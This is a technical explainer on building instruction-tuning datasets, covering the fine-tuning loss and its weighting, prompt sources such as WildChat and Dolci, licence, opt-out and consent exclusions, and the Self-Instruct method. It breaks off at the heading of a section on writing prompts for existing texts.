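# Building instruction-tuning datasets from base-model outputs and prompt collections: what to select and what to exclude

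## What an instruction-tuning dataset is and what its curator decides

An instruction-tuning dataset is a collection of requests paired with the answers a language model should give. Developers use it to turn a base model, which has learned only to predict text, into an instruct model, which answers requests. The training is ordinary supervised learning, usually called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The code for it is short, and the hard part is deciding which examples to include.

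A language model reads and writes tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A base model assigns a probability to every possible next token; the software picks one, appends it and repeats. Nothing in this procedure requires the model to answer a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that receives "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy, which is a likely continuation if the text is a quiz sheet. Making the model larger does not fix this. When Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B, a very large base model from Meta, the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it produced the right name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an instruct model that the Allen Institute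 for AI trained from the same base, replied in two sentences and stopped. Both models could name the president, but the further training taught Tülu to treat the text as a question and stop after answering it.

A training example is therefore one flat sequence: a marker that opens the user's turn, the words "What is the capital of France?", a marker that closes the turn, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the words "The capital of France is Paris.", and an end marker. A system message with standing instructions, such as today's date, may come first. When somebody later uses the model, the software supplies everything up to the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. So an instruct model still continues text, but in a format where an answer always comes next and then ends. Base models learn to do this quickly. Lambert describes a small exercise that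 trains a one-billion-parameter base model on No Robots, a set of about 9,500 human-written examples. At the start the model rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the role markers, and after a few hundred updates it gives concise answers that end properly.

The choice of markers (the chat template) has some effect on scores. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, tried five templates on an early version of their data and got average scores from 51.6 to 53.0. The examples were the same each time, so a one-point difference between two datasets may come from the template.

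### The training objective

Training changes the model's weights so that the answer tokens become more probable given the prompt. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, give the standard objective, here in slightly simpler notation:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{\sum_i \sum_j \log P(r_{i,j} \mid p_i, r_{i,1}, \dots, r_{i,j-1})}{\sum_i |r_i|}$$

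The prompt of example *i* is *p*, the *j*-th token of its answer is *r*, and |*r*| is the number of tokens in that answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all answer tokens. A token with probability one half has a loss of 0.69, and a token with probability one hundredth has a loss of 4.6. Pretraining uses the same loss on every token. Instruction tuning usually leaves the prompt tokens out of the loss, so the model receives them as input but isn't trained to predict them, because it isn't meant to write the user's half of the conversation.

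Lambert explains that for conversations with several turns, some developers compute the loss only on the last assistant turn and others on every assistant turn. When every assistant turn counts toward the loss, the model is also trained on any careless reply in the middle of a conversation, and a curator who inspects only final answers will miss it.

Leaving the prompt out of the loss is a convention, and it may not be the best choice. Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models, covering every combination of five base models, three datasets and 35 settings of the weights on prompt and answer tokens. The conventional setting never had the best average over five benchmarks, and the best setting beat it by an average of 6.55 per cent in relative terms. But they chose the best of the 35 settings using the same benchmarks on which they report the gain, so the figure is an upper bound and some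 of it is probably luck. The gain was under 3 per cent in more than half of the fifteen pairings of model and dataset. These results are weak evidence for abandoning the convention, though they do show that it shouldn't be assumed to be the best setting.

Later sections use the terms perplexity and embedding. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and it measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens at every step. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, with similar texts getting lists that are close together. Programs use embeddings to find near-duplicates or to sort a pool by topic.

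Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights, while LoRA freezes them and trains a small addition. In *Synthesize, Partition, then Adapt*, Wen and Chaudhuri (2024) write the adapted weight matrix as W + BA, where W is *d* × *d*, B is *d* × *r*, A is *r* × *d*, and *r* is the rank. When *d* is 4,096 and *r* is 16, B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent of the 16.8 million in W. Data-selection results from one method may not hold for the other, so it helps to check which one a study used. Wen and Chaudhuri found that LoRA training on 15 per cent of a 75,000-example coding dataset scored about as well as training on all of it, but cautioned that this does not show the same for full fine-tuning.

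### Long answers and short answers

Choosing how to average the training loss is in effect a decision about the data, because it changes how much each answer counts without changing the files. Suppose a dataset has ten answers of 500 tokens and 1,000 answers of 5 tokens. Each group has 5,000 tokens, so if the code averages over all tokens, the two groups have equal weight. If it averages within each answer and then across answers, the ten long answers have only about one per cent of the weight.

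Published formulas do not always make clear whether examples or tokens count equally. Wen and Chaudhuri's formula gives long answers more weight even though it divides by the number of examples, because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens. Examples count equally only if the code also divides each answer's sum by that answer's length.

Developers have made this choice by accident. Lambert and colleagues noticed that models trained with their own code did worse than models trained elsewhere, and traced most of the gap to gradient accumulation, which saves memory by processing a batch in pieces. For two answers with total losses l₁ and l₂ and lengths n₁ and n₂, the loss was (l₁ + l₂)/(n₁ + n₂) when they were processed together, but the mean of l₁/n₁ and l₂/n₂ when they were processed one at a time. The memory setting had therefore changed how the examples were weighted.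 They switched to a plain sum over tokens, which weights tokens equally, and found it generally better on their early mixtures.

The right weighting depends on what the answers are for. *LongWriter* (2024), a project to make models write very long texts, reports that averaging by sequence hurt performance on long outputs, so it averages by token. *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026), which describes a model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, uses samples whose lengths differ by up to a factor of a hundred. It rejects both options because long samples dominate a token average and a sample average encourages brevity. Instead, it scales each sample by the inverse square root of its number of masked tokens. Applied to the answer lengths above, that rule would give the ten long answers about 9 per cent of the weight. In reinforcement learning, *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes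 two runs that differ only in the line of code that sets this weighting; one drifted toward concise answers and the other toward rambling ones.

The number of examples from each source is a poor description of a mixture. A source that supplies a tenth of the examples can supply most of the tokens and therefore, under the usual loss, most of the training signal.

### From recast academic tasks to multi-stage training

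The first instruction-tuning datasets reused existing material. The builders of FLAN and T0 took academic datasets for tasks such as classification and question answering and put them into templates worded as instructions. *A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts 170 datasets and 2,052 handwritten templates in P3, the collection behind T0. In 2022, OpenAI used roughly 10,000 mostly human-written examples for the first of InstructGPT's three training stages. Later datasets were generated by models. Self-Instruct used a base model to produce both tasks and answers, and Alpaca used the same method with an OpenAI model to get 52,002 examples. In 2023, LIMA used only 1,000 hand-picked examples, and according to Zhang and colleagues, its good results turned research from generating data toward selecting it. Tülu 3, in 2024, used 939,344 prompts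 for SFT, followed by preference tuning and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, was trained first on more than 100,000 reasoning samples from an earlier model and then with large-scale reinforcement learning. The resulting model supplied most of a new set of about 800,000 supervised examples. Several 2026 recipes, including those in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), start with general SFT, train a set of specialist teachers, and then merge them into one student that learns from the teachers' evaluations of its own outputs.

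Reinforcement learning now takes a growing share of the compute, and it needs different data from SFT, which needs prompts with answers. As *Select and Improve* (2026) formulates it, reinforcement learning needs only prompts and a reward function that returns 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, because the model supplies the responses. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, reports over 100 million rollouts (attempts by the model at a task) in four weeks on about 10,500 processors.

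All these recipes still start with supervised data, but developers disagree about how much the model should learn from it. The SFT stage in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* covers the full range of reasoning and agent tasks, well beyond the chat format. Meta's team, in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), trained for about one pass over each dataset and prioritised formatting, quality and coverage over repetition, so that the model's outputs would stay varied for later stages. Reinforcement learning can also supply supervised data, as when Meta took answers for Muse Glimmer from a larger model's reinforcement-learning runs. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) argues that all modern post-training has in effect returned to supervised learning, because it fits models to predefined benchmarks and desired behaviours. That seems a fair criticism of developers' aims, but it is less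 helpful to someone assembling data, for whom it matters a great deal whether a task needs a written answer or only a way to check one.

Lambert adds, as a working principle, that later training stages can repair some of the noise in instruction-tuning data. If so, a dataset needs stricter curation when instruction tuning is the last stage than when reinforcement learning follows.

### The decisions, in order

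A curator's decisions are easy to follow in Tülu 3 because Lambert and colleagues published the data and explained most of their choices.

1. Purpose. They named the skills they wanted (knowledge recall, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction following, chat and safety) and chose benchmarks for each, with a second group of benchmarks whose scores they did not look at during development.
2. Prompts. They collected public datasets and generated new prompts where they saw gaps. The pool came to 23.3 million.
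3. The author of the answers. Answers by humans or by leading models stayed. Where a prompt had no answer, or one from a weaker model, GPT-4o usually wrote a new one.
4. Exclusions. Out went material with doubtful licences, empty messages, answers that mentioned models or their developers, and prompts that overlapped with the tests.
5. Reduction. The 23.3 million prompts became 939,344. This looks like severe selection across the board, but one mathematics collection accounts for nearly all of it: it had 22 million prompts and the team kept 50,000.
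6. Proportions. They first built a separate mixture for each skill, to see how high its score could go when nothing else mattered, then combined the mixtures and adjusted.
7. Checks. They trained the 70-billion-parameter model with three random seeds on the same data, and the average score ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. A comparison of two datasets from one run each can easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the data.

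The order is a guide, and real projects return to earlier steps. The Tülu 3 team ran several rounds of decontamination after it had begun mixing, and scores dropped slightly each time. But purpose has to come first because it determines how much data is enough. Lambert observes that a few thousand examples can change a model's style and raise its scores on chat benchmarks without a matching gain in harder skills. A curator who wants a pleasant tone is right to keep different examples from the same pool than one who wants better mathematics.

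### Rules that exclude and scores that rank

Steps 4 and 5 both discard examples, but they are separate steps because they do so for different reasons. An exclusion rule removes an example, however useful, because of its licence, its overlap with a test or its broken format. A score then ranks the remaining examples, because the budget does not cover all of them.

Zhang and colleagues formalize the scoring half. A method picks a subset of *m* examples from a pool of *n*, and the best method is the one whose subset does best on some evaluation. In a common version, a function combines several measurements of each example into a single score, and the method keeps every example that scores above a threshold.

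*Muse Glimmer 30B* uses both kinds of cut. Meta selected by score, keeping records of the teacher's work whose reward exceeded a threshold. It also rejected records with malformed messages or invalid tool calls, and any that revealed which model the teacher was, so that the student would not adopt the teacher's identity. If the team had needed twice as much data, it could have lowered the reward threshold and accepted somewhat weaker examples, but it would have had no reason to accept records that identified the teacher.

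Exclusions need their own pass, separate from quality scoring. A question copied from a benchmark, with a clear and correct answer, will score highly on almost any measure of quality, and so will a well-written answer from a source without a licence. The exclusion pass should preferably come before scoring, which also saves the cost of using a large model to grade examples that will be removed anyway.

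A training set's usefulness can still affect how much of it is removed for overlapping with a benchmark. When a set overlapped with the benchmarks they used during development, Lambert and colleagues always removed the matching examples, and they dropped the rest of the set too if the model did about as well without it.

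## Choosing prompt sources and excluding unfit ones

Prompts for instruction tuning come from academic datasets rewritten as instructions, chatbot logs, people who agree to write prompts, and language models. Most large mixtures draw on all four. Tülu 3, for example, has 89,982 examples from the academic collection Flan v2, 100,000 from the chatbot log WildChat, 116,632 from three sets by volunteers or paid writers, and 284,919 whose prompts a model generated from descriptions of different users. Most of the rest is mathematics, code and safety data.

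### Four kinds of prompt source

Academic datasets are the easiest source of examples in bulk. Suppose a dataset has 50,000 film reviews, each labeled 0 or 1. A template puts the question "Is this review positive or negative?" before each review and turns the label into a word, so writing one question produces 50,000 examples. T0 uses templates written in a shared tool, PromptSource. Super-NaturalInstructions (2022) instead gives a full definition for each of its 1,616 tasks, usually with examples of right and wrong answers. The Flan Collection (2023) combines these and other sets into more than 1,800 tasks.

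Academic datasets cover many tasks, but they are tasks that researchers had a reason to score. They include tasks few people bring to a chatbot, such as deciding whether one sentence entails another, and they rarely include requests such as help with an awkward email. Their answers are often a single word, which teaches a model to be curt. One answer can also be far more common than the others. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) found that 97.6 per cent of the 52,944 yes-or-no answers in RSRCC, a set of questions about images, were "yes". Among RSRCC's 50,923 questions with four options, the fourth option was correct 0.1 per cent of the time. A model trained on this data can learn to guess "yes" and still score well on any test drawn from the same source. Counting the answers takes a few minutes and can reveal such imbalances before a dataset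 is accepted.

Chat logs are more realistic than academic tasks because real users make typos, change the subject, and paste in half a document and then write "shorter". WildChat gathered about a million conversations by offering free access to OpenAI's chat models to people who agreed to have their chats collected and published. But a log covers only what its users wanted. WildChat has many near-identical requests for image-generator prompts, and automatic classifiers flag roughly a tenth of its user messages as toxic. Cleaning a log and dealing with the personal details in it also costs more than providing the chatbot.

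A mixture built without a chat log can easily end up with too little real conversation. Xu and colleagues describe Apertus 1.5, a family of openly documented models from a Swiss public project, and do not list WildChat among the sources of its supervised text data. Only about 30,000 of the 3,707,851 text examples have three or more turns. To get conversations in which the user's wishes change, the team had one model plan a dialogue with a hidden trap, such as an early instruction that a later question relies on without repeating it. The same model then played the assistant, and a second model checked whether the assistant had fallen for the trap.

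Asking people to write prompts gives the curator control over topics, and the writers can agree to the terms in advance. OpenAssistant recruited over 13,500 volunteers, who played both user and assistant and wrote 161,443 messages in 35 languages. Databricks, a software company, had more than 5,000 of its employees write the roughly 15,000 prompts and answers in Dolly. These sets are small for the effort involved. People asked to write prompts also tend to produce tidy, self-contained questions, which are probably not what they would type when stuck on something at work. The writers may also be unrepresentative of users. Of 226 OpenAssistant contributors who answered a survey, 201 were men, and the median age was 26.

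Model-written prompts, the subject of the next section, are cheap and can target any gap, but they tend to repeat themselves.

For a general assistant, it makes sense to start with logs and human-written prompts, since they are the best evidence of what people ask, and to use the other two kinds for skills that users' questions rarely require. Olmo 3 roughly follows this approach, though its proportions may be surprising.

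### Where the prompts for Olmo 3 came from

The Allen Institute for AI released the Olmo 3 family of models with all of its training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) calls the post-training part of that data Dolci. Dolci has separate sets for a Think model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and an Instruct model, which answers directly. The supervised set for the 7-billion-parameter Think model breaks down as follows.

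| Skill | Where the prompts came from | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, code and science | OpenThoughts3, a public reasoning dataset | 941,166 |
| Programming | Python problems prepared for Dolci | 466,677 |
| Following precise instructions | Two sets prepared for Dolci, with constraints a program can check | 358,915 |
| Programming | The code part of a public Nvidia dataset | 113,777 |
| Reasoning with verified answers | SYNTHETIC-2, a public dataset | 104,569 |
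| Languages other than English | Aya, written by volunteers | 98,597 |
| General chat | WildChat and OpenAssistant | 89,854 |
| Safety | Three public datasets | 89,642 |
| Working with tables | TableGPT, a public dataset | 4,981 |
| Total | | 2,268,178 |

Chat prompts from real users and volunteers make up only 4 per cent. The large entries cover skills whose answers a program can check, which suits a model that will later be trained with reinforcement learning. The number of examples also overstates the variety. OpenThoughts3 pairs each question with up to sixteen sampled answers, so its 941,166 examples may contain only about 60,000 different questions. Counting distinct prompts gives a better measure of what a source covers.

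Several of the smaller sources also appeared in Tülu 3. OpenAssistant supplied 7,132 examples to Tülu 3 and 6,800 to this set, and Aya supplied 100,000 and then 98,597, so nearly all of the prompts carried over. The team did not reuse the answers, because a Think model has to learn from answers that begin with a long reasoning trace, and the old ones had none. The Instruct set needs no traces, but the team replaced answers from older models there too, since a prompt from 2023 may be as useful as ever while its answer shows the limits of a 2023 model. The Instruct set also has new data for function calling, where the model requests information from outside software, because the older collections had little of it.

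Other teams now treat Dolci the same way. For preference training, Xu and colleagues kept the prompts from a Dolci set, discarded every response and preference label, and generated new responses with 24 models. The team also replaced the answers in a public Nvidia safety dataset, where some answers refused harmless requests and others complied with dangerous ones. Bad answers are therefore a weak reason to reject a source with good prompts. The reasons to reject a whole source are mostly legal or ethical, and regenerating the answers does not fix a legal or ethical problem with the prompts.

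### Licences, and licences that somebody has changed

Compliance was a design goal for the first Apertus models, from September 2025. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) explains that the team sorted candidate datasets by licence and accepted only those that met two conditions. The licence had to explicitly permit redistribution and commercial use, and the collection had to be documented and reproducible, which in practice means that the dataset has versions or that the team may republish it. The team rejected datasets with non-commercial licences, share-alike licences (which require derived works to carry the same licence), and ambiguous or missing licences.

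This rule excludes some of the best-known human-written data. Dolly's licence is share-alike and No Robots' is non-commercial, so both fail, while OpenAssistant passes. The rule is also hard to apply. Wikipedia's text has a share-alike licence, yet 883,513 of the supervised examples for the first Apertus are questions and answers based on Wikipedia.

Most instruction data comes in compound datasets, which combine many datasets under one licence and are harder to judge than a dataset with a single author. If a publisher releases a compound under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence but one component was restricted to non-commercial use, that restriction still applies, because the publisher could not give away rights it never had. Hernández-Cano and colleagues therefore compared the licence of each compound with those of all its components and dropped material with an invalid new licence, which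 they found only rarely. A program then removed the unacceptable rows by rules specific to each dataset and kept a log. This filtering works only if each row records its source, so a compound dataset without an origin column is a poor choice even when its licence looks permissive.

A dataset's licence may not cover all the text in it. Evidence Inference 2.0 is a medical dataset for judging whether a treatment in a clinical trial raised an outcome, lowered it or made no significant difference. Its prompts and annotations have the permissive MIT licence, but the trial articles have their own licences. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, used a script to read each article's licence statement and accepted only articles under the Creative Commons attribution licence or public-domain dedication, or in the public domain. If parts of a statement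 conflicted, Li applied the most restrictive one. Of 2,657 training articles, 1,431 passed. A curator who relied on the MIT label would also have accepted the other 1,226.

Li did not release the model trained on all the articles, because it is legally unsettled whether weights trained on restricted text may carry an open licence. The released model's licensing is also uncertain, because Li started from the weights of an earlier model, and nobody had checked the licences of that model's training abstracts one by one. A licence review that covers only the newest dataset can therefore miss restricted material used to train the starting weights.

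Apertus 1.5 extended the same policy to images and audio. The review checks the upstream source, its revision, the declared licence, the component datasets and, where possible, the origin of individual samples. For compound medical and satellite-image datasets, Xu and colleagues approved individual components or records and ignored the licence attached to the whole dataset. The public data summary from Project Apertus (2026) confirms that the exclusion covers share-alike, non-commercial and other restrictive licences. Between the two versions, the supervised text data fell from 4,184,087 examples to 3,707,851. The drop can't be attributed to licence review alone, because the team was also shifting toward mathematics, code and instruction following. Li's figure of 46 per cent of one dataset's articles is the nearest thing to a count of what licences remove.

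### When the owner, or the user, has not agreed

A permissive licence is not enough if the people whose text it covers object to its use. Website owners can state an objection in robots.txt, a file that lists pages crawlers should not visit. The Apertus team also applied the January 2025 versions of these files to crawls from earlier years, because they thought a current objection should cover old copies. In talk slides on Apertus, Schlag (2026) reports that respecting opt-outs removes 8 per cent of the English data and 4 per cent of the rest, apparently referring to pretraining text. For the supervised data, Hernández-Cano and colleagues also excluded datasets from providers that had opted out, and they name Reddit and Stack Exchange as examples of sources that fail their rules.

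Checking whether a site has opted out requires a web address, which datasets often don't keep. How a curator treats sources whose opt-out status is unknown therefore matters more than the opt-out rule itself. For MINT-1T, a huge collection of web pages with images, Xu and colleagues compared two policies. Accepting only pages from domains whose robots.txt they had on file would have discarded about 96 per cent of the collection. Removing only pages from domains known to have opted out discarded about 2 per cent. They chose the second policy, consistent with their treatment of text. Where a dataset kept only the address of an image host, they recorded that the check was impossible. That seems right, though a stricter curator could reasonably refuse such a source.

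Personal data is mainly a problem in logs, where people paste in job applications, medical letters and code with passwords in it. A curator can often remove such rows or mask the details, so finding some personal data is not enough to refuse a source. If a log has so much that a filter will clearly miss a good deal of it, refusal is safer, because a model may repeat its training data.

Missing consent is more serious, because filtering can't fix it. Individual conversations in WildChat and ShareGPT look much alike, but the two datasets were collected differently. WildChat's users agreed to collection before they started typing. ShareGPT, which was used to train several early chat models, came from a website where people had posted their ChatGPT conversations for others to read, and nobody had asked them about training.

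### Terms that restrict training on a model's outputs

If a model generated the text, its developer's terms may also restrict how the text can be used. In 2025, OpenAI's terms of use forbade customers from using outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic and Google had similar clauses. Models with downloadable weights can have conditions too. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence allows training on the model's outputs, but anyone who distributes a model improved this way must put "Llama" at the start of its name. The previous Llama licence prohibited using outputs to improve other language models. Because terms differ between products and change over time, a curator should read the ones that apply on the day of generation and save a dated copy.

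A dataset's licence is not a reliable guide to these terms. WildChat has an open licence, but OpenAI's models wrote its answers. The first Apertus mixture contains 298,556 WildChat examples, so the data passed a review of dataset licences. A lawyer would need to determine whether the provider's terms bind someone who downloads the answers from a third party and never accepted those terms. A team can avoid this question by keeping the users' prompts and generating new answers with a model whose licence allows it. The same approach would work for most of the model-written collections, as long as the prompts did not come from a restricted model.

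### What licence exclusion costs in performance

Hernández-Cano and colleagues measured how filtering Tülu 3's data affects performance. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, partway through pretraining at 10 trillion tokens, on several versions of the mixture. Removing only test questions made almost no difference. Removing restrictively licensed examples as well lowered the average score over 13 benchmarks from 0.443 to 0.417, which they report as a 5.8 per cent drop.

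The two reported averages are identical to the scores in the column for BBQ, a test of social bias, so they were probably misreported. A plain mean of the 13 columns falls from 0.466 to 0.435. More importantly, almost all of the drop comes from two ways of scoring the same test, MMLU, which asks multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

| Benchmark | Before licence filtering | After |
|---|---|---|
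| MMLU with reasoning | 0.538 | 0.391 |
| MMLU with reasoning, strict scoring | 0.513 | 0.253 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.486 | 0.518 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.479 | 0.501 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.353 | 0.384 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.547 | 0.542 |
| DROP (reading) | 0.461 | 0.430 |
| ToxiGen (toxic language) | 0.642 | 0.598 |

If we leave out the two MMLU columns and the doubtful BBQ column, the mean of the other ten goes from 0.457 to 0.460, so licence filtering did not lower the average score on those benchmarks.

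MMLU probably fell because the model lost some of its habit of answering multiple-choice questions in the expected form, and much less of its knowledge. Strict scoring lowered the score by only 0.025 relative to more lenient scoring before filtering, but by 0.138 afterwards. On Global-MMLU, which has the same kind of questions in many languages, the score fell only from 0.529 to 0.500. Removing Flan v2 is a likely cause. It supplied nearly a tenth of Tülu 3's examples, many of them short academic questions with fixed answer options, and the Apertus team treated its licence as non-permissive when it filtered preference prompts. This is a guess, since nobody has published a run that removes Flan v2 alone.

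The experiment also has no run in which the same number of examples was removed at random, so one cannot separate the effect of losing these particular examples from the effect of having fewer. Each version has only one score. Tülu 3's average moved by 2.6 points when only the random seed changed, though on a different model and different tests, so a 3-point fall in an average is close to what chance could produce. A 26-point fall on one benchmark is much less likely to be due to chance.

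Li measured the effect more carefully, but on a much narrower task. Averaged over three runs, the model trained on only the 1,431 permissively licensed articles was 1.2 percentage points less accurate (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 2.1) than the model trained with the same configuration on all 2,657. The model trained on all the articles was right 94.1 per cent of the time, so the filtered version made about a fifth more errors. Li had registered this comparison before testing the filtered model. The comparison also lacks a random baseline, but this matters less here because articles with restrictive licences are presumably much like the others. The filter removed nearly half the articles, and the drop in accuracy is about what one would expect from halving the data.

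General instruction tuning is closer to the Apertus case. Its data comes from many sources, each with its own licence, so a licence rule can remove a whole kind of example. Neither percentage will transfer to another mixture. If five sources teach arithmetic and one is refused, the effect may be too small to notice. But if the refused source was the only one with multiple-choice questions, the model may fail a multiple-choice test even though it knows the material. A curator can estimate the loss before training by listing which accepted sources still cover each skill. Prompts for a missing format are usually easy to write or generate, but missing knowledge, such as the content of restricted medical articles, is much harder to replace.

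### The record for each source

All of these decisions depend on facts that are easier to record when a source arrives than to reconstruct a year later. The record needs at least five fields, filled in here for Li's use of Evidence Inference 2.0.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Origin | Public repository for prompts and annotations; article text from PubMed Central |
| Revision | A fixed commit of the repository |
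| Licence | MIT for prompts and annotations; each article's own licence for its text |
| Generating model | None: people wrote the prompts and labels |
| Decision | 1,431 training articles accepted and 1,226 refused, under the rule stated above |

The record should also list rejected sources and why they were rejected. Otherwise a colleague may later find the same dataset and add it. Li's release also has a file that credits each of the 1,610 articles used for training and validation and gives its identifier and licence, as attribution licences require.

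The Apertus 1.5 team maintains a public inventory that lists, for each image and audio dataset, its pinned revision, download script, processing steps, licence filters and the training stages that use it. Some of the team's own accidents show why such records are useful. The first pretraining run of the 8-billion-parameter model started without the high-quality English web text, the mathematics and the code, because the files were spread over personal directories and there was no complete list of them. The launch scripts found only some of the files, text performance fell, and the team had to discard the run and start again. Later an automatic clean-up deleted parts of the processed data, but the team lost nothing permanently because every dataset had a preparation script. Another script, meant to remove test questions, deleted an entire dataset because one sample was flagged. Counting examples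 before and after each step would expose such an error immediately.

A dataset often needs to record the generating model for every example, not only for every source. When Xu and colleagues found that answers in EuroBlocks, a multilingual dataset, still presented the assistant as another developer's model, they regenerated them with several models chosen at random. A single label for the whole dataset would no longer be accurate. If the licence of one of those models later turned out to be a problem, a team with only that label would have to discard all 286,381 examples to be sure of removing the affected ones.

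## Having a base model write the tasks and the answers

A base model asked for a training example may continue the request instead of carrying it out, so the curator has to write the beginning of a document that would naturally continue with a task or an answer. In 2022 and 2023, researchers developed three ways to do this, partly to avoid depending on models that other companies had already tuned. In Self-Instruct, the model writes both the tasks and the answers. In instruction backtranslation, it writes prompts for texts that people wrote. In principle-driven self-alignment, it answers by following written rules, which the curator then leaves out of the training data.

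### Self-Instruct, step by step

In *SELF-INSTRUCT*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) used the largest GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter base model, through OpenAI's paid API. They and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one example consisting of an output and, if needed, an input. For instance, "Sort the given list ascendingly" needs a list as input, while a question about exercises for belly fat needs no input.

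Every prompt for new tasks starts with the line "Come up with a series of tasks:", lists eight numbered instructions, and ends with "Task 9:". The most likely continuation is more tasks, and GPT-3 writes them until it stops on its own, reaches the length limit, or gets to number 16. Six of the eight examples come at random from the human-written seeds, and two come from tasks the model wrote earlier. The model-written examples add variety, while the human-written ones presumably keep the list from drifting away from sensible requests.

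GPT-3 then labels each new instruction as a classification task or not. A classification task here is any task with a small, fixed set of possible answers. The prompt includes 31 labeled seed instructions as examples, of which 12 are classification tasks and 19 are not.

The tasks are sorted because the model writes instances differently for each group in the next step. For non-classification tasks, it writes an input and then the output. For classification tasks, this order produces unbalanced labels. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote grammatical sentences, so nearly every example would have had the same label. Wang and colleagues therefore reversed the order for classification, so the model first lists the possible labels and then writes an input for each.

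Given an instruction *I*, the input-first order draws an input *x* from P(*x* | *I*) and then a label *y* from P(*y* | *x*, *I*). The share of each label therefore depends on which inputs the model is likely to generate. The output-first order fixes *y* and draws *x* from P(*x* | *y*, *I*), so every label gets an input, even when the model assigns such inputs low probability. However, GPT-3 may write an input that does not fit its label.

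The filters are simple rules that don't check whether an answer is correct. A new instruction enters the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity, a measure of overlap in wording, is below 0.7 against every instruction already there. The filters remove instructions containing words such as "image" or "graph", since GPT-3 cannot process images. They also discard duplicate instances, instances that give different outputs for the same input, instructions that are too long or too short, and outputs that repeat the input.

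Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the data it had generated, making two passes and computing the loss only on the outputs. They varied the layout, for instance by sometimes leaving out the words "Task:" and "Input:", so that the model would not depend on one format. Generating the data cost about $600 and the fine-tuning cost $338.

### What the data looked like and what it did

The procedure produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances. The outputs averaged 18.9 words. To check quality, one of the researchers read one instance from each of 200 randomly chosen instructions. The instruction described a valid task in 92 per cent of cases, the input suited the instruction in 79 per cent, and the output was correct and acceptable in 58 per cent. Only 54 per cent of the examples were valid in every field. Sampling error alone gives that last figure a margin of about seven percentage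 points either way, and a second reader might have judged some examples differently.

The main test was 119 unseen tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, scored by ROUGE-L against reference answers on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, no further training | 6.8 |
| T5-LM, a base model with 11 billion parameters | 25.7 |
| GPT-3 trained on T0's data | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 trained on its own data (Self-Instruct) | 39.9 |
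| InstructGPT, first version | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 trained on Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 trained on both its own data and Super-NaturalInstructions | 51.6 |

A good part of the rise from 6.8 to 39.9, the result people usually quote, probably comes from GPT-3 learning to answer briefly and then stop. Before tuning, GPT-3 scored below a base model one sixteenth its size, which can hardly be due to a lack of ability. Wang and colleagues found that it usually wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and did not know when to stop, and they ran the test without a marker to cut off its output. Extra text lowers the score even when it follows a correct answer. The score on this benchmark also stopped improving after a few hundred instructions, as one would expect if the model was mainly learning a format.

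Wang and colleagues also wrote 252 practical tasks, such as emails and social media posts, and rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. When answers with minor flaws were counted as acceptable, the Self-Instruct model came within 5 per cent of the first InstructGPT and did far better than GPT-3 trained on the academic collections. The second comparison slightly favours the Self-Instruct model, because the same group wrote the seeds and the test. The seed instructions are closer in wording to these 252 tasks (average similarity 0.34) than to the academic test (0.21).

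On the practical tasks, performance improved with more data up to about 16,000 instructions, then nearly levelled off. Better answers helped more. When a later InstructGPT model rewrote every output, with the instructions and inputs unchanged, the model trained on the new outputs did 10 per cent better than the one trained on GPT-3's own answers. Once a dataset has 16,000 such examples, any remaining money is therefore better spent on improving the answers before generating more tasks.

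### Why partly wrong answers still helped

A model can improve by training on its own output even when nearly half of the examples contain errors. Wang and colleagues explain that most of the faulty examples still have the right format or are partly correct. In one, the instruction asks what an author thinks of part-time work but supplies no text. GPT-3 made up a paragraph and then correctly described the attitude expressed in it. The example is invalid, but it still shows a response that addresses the question and then stops.

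Every example pairs a task with an answer, but the mistakes mostly differ from one example to the next, so training strengthens the habit of answering more than it strengthens any particular mistake. The dataset is also far too small to be the source of what the model knows. Its outputs total about 1.6 million words, a tiny fraction of GPT-3's pretraining text.

If this account is right, it holds only for scattered errors. A recurring error, such as calling every sentence grammatical, is a pattern the model will learn. Two invalid examples in the published sample suggest a recurring error of this kind, because GPT-3 responds with Python code to questions about the model's salary and about friends who like football or chess. Scattered errors also do some harm, as the 10 per cent gain from rewritten answers shows.

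### Writing the prompt for a text that already exists

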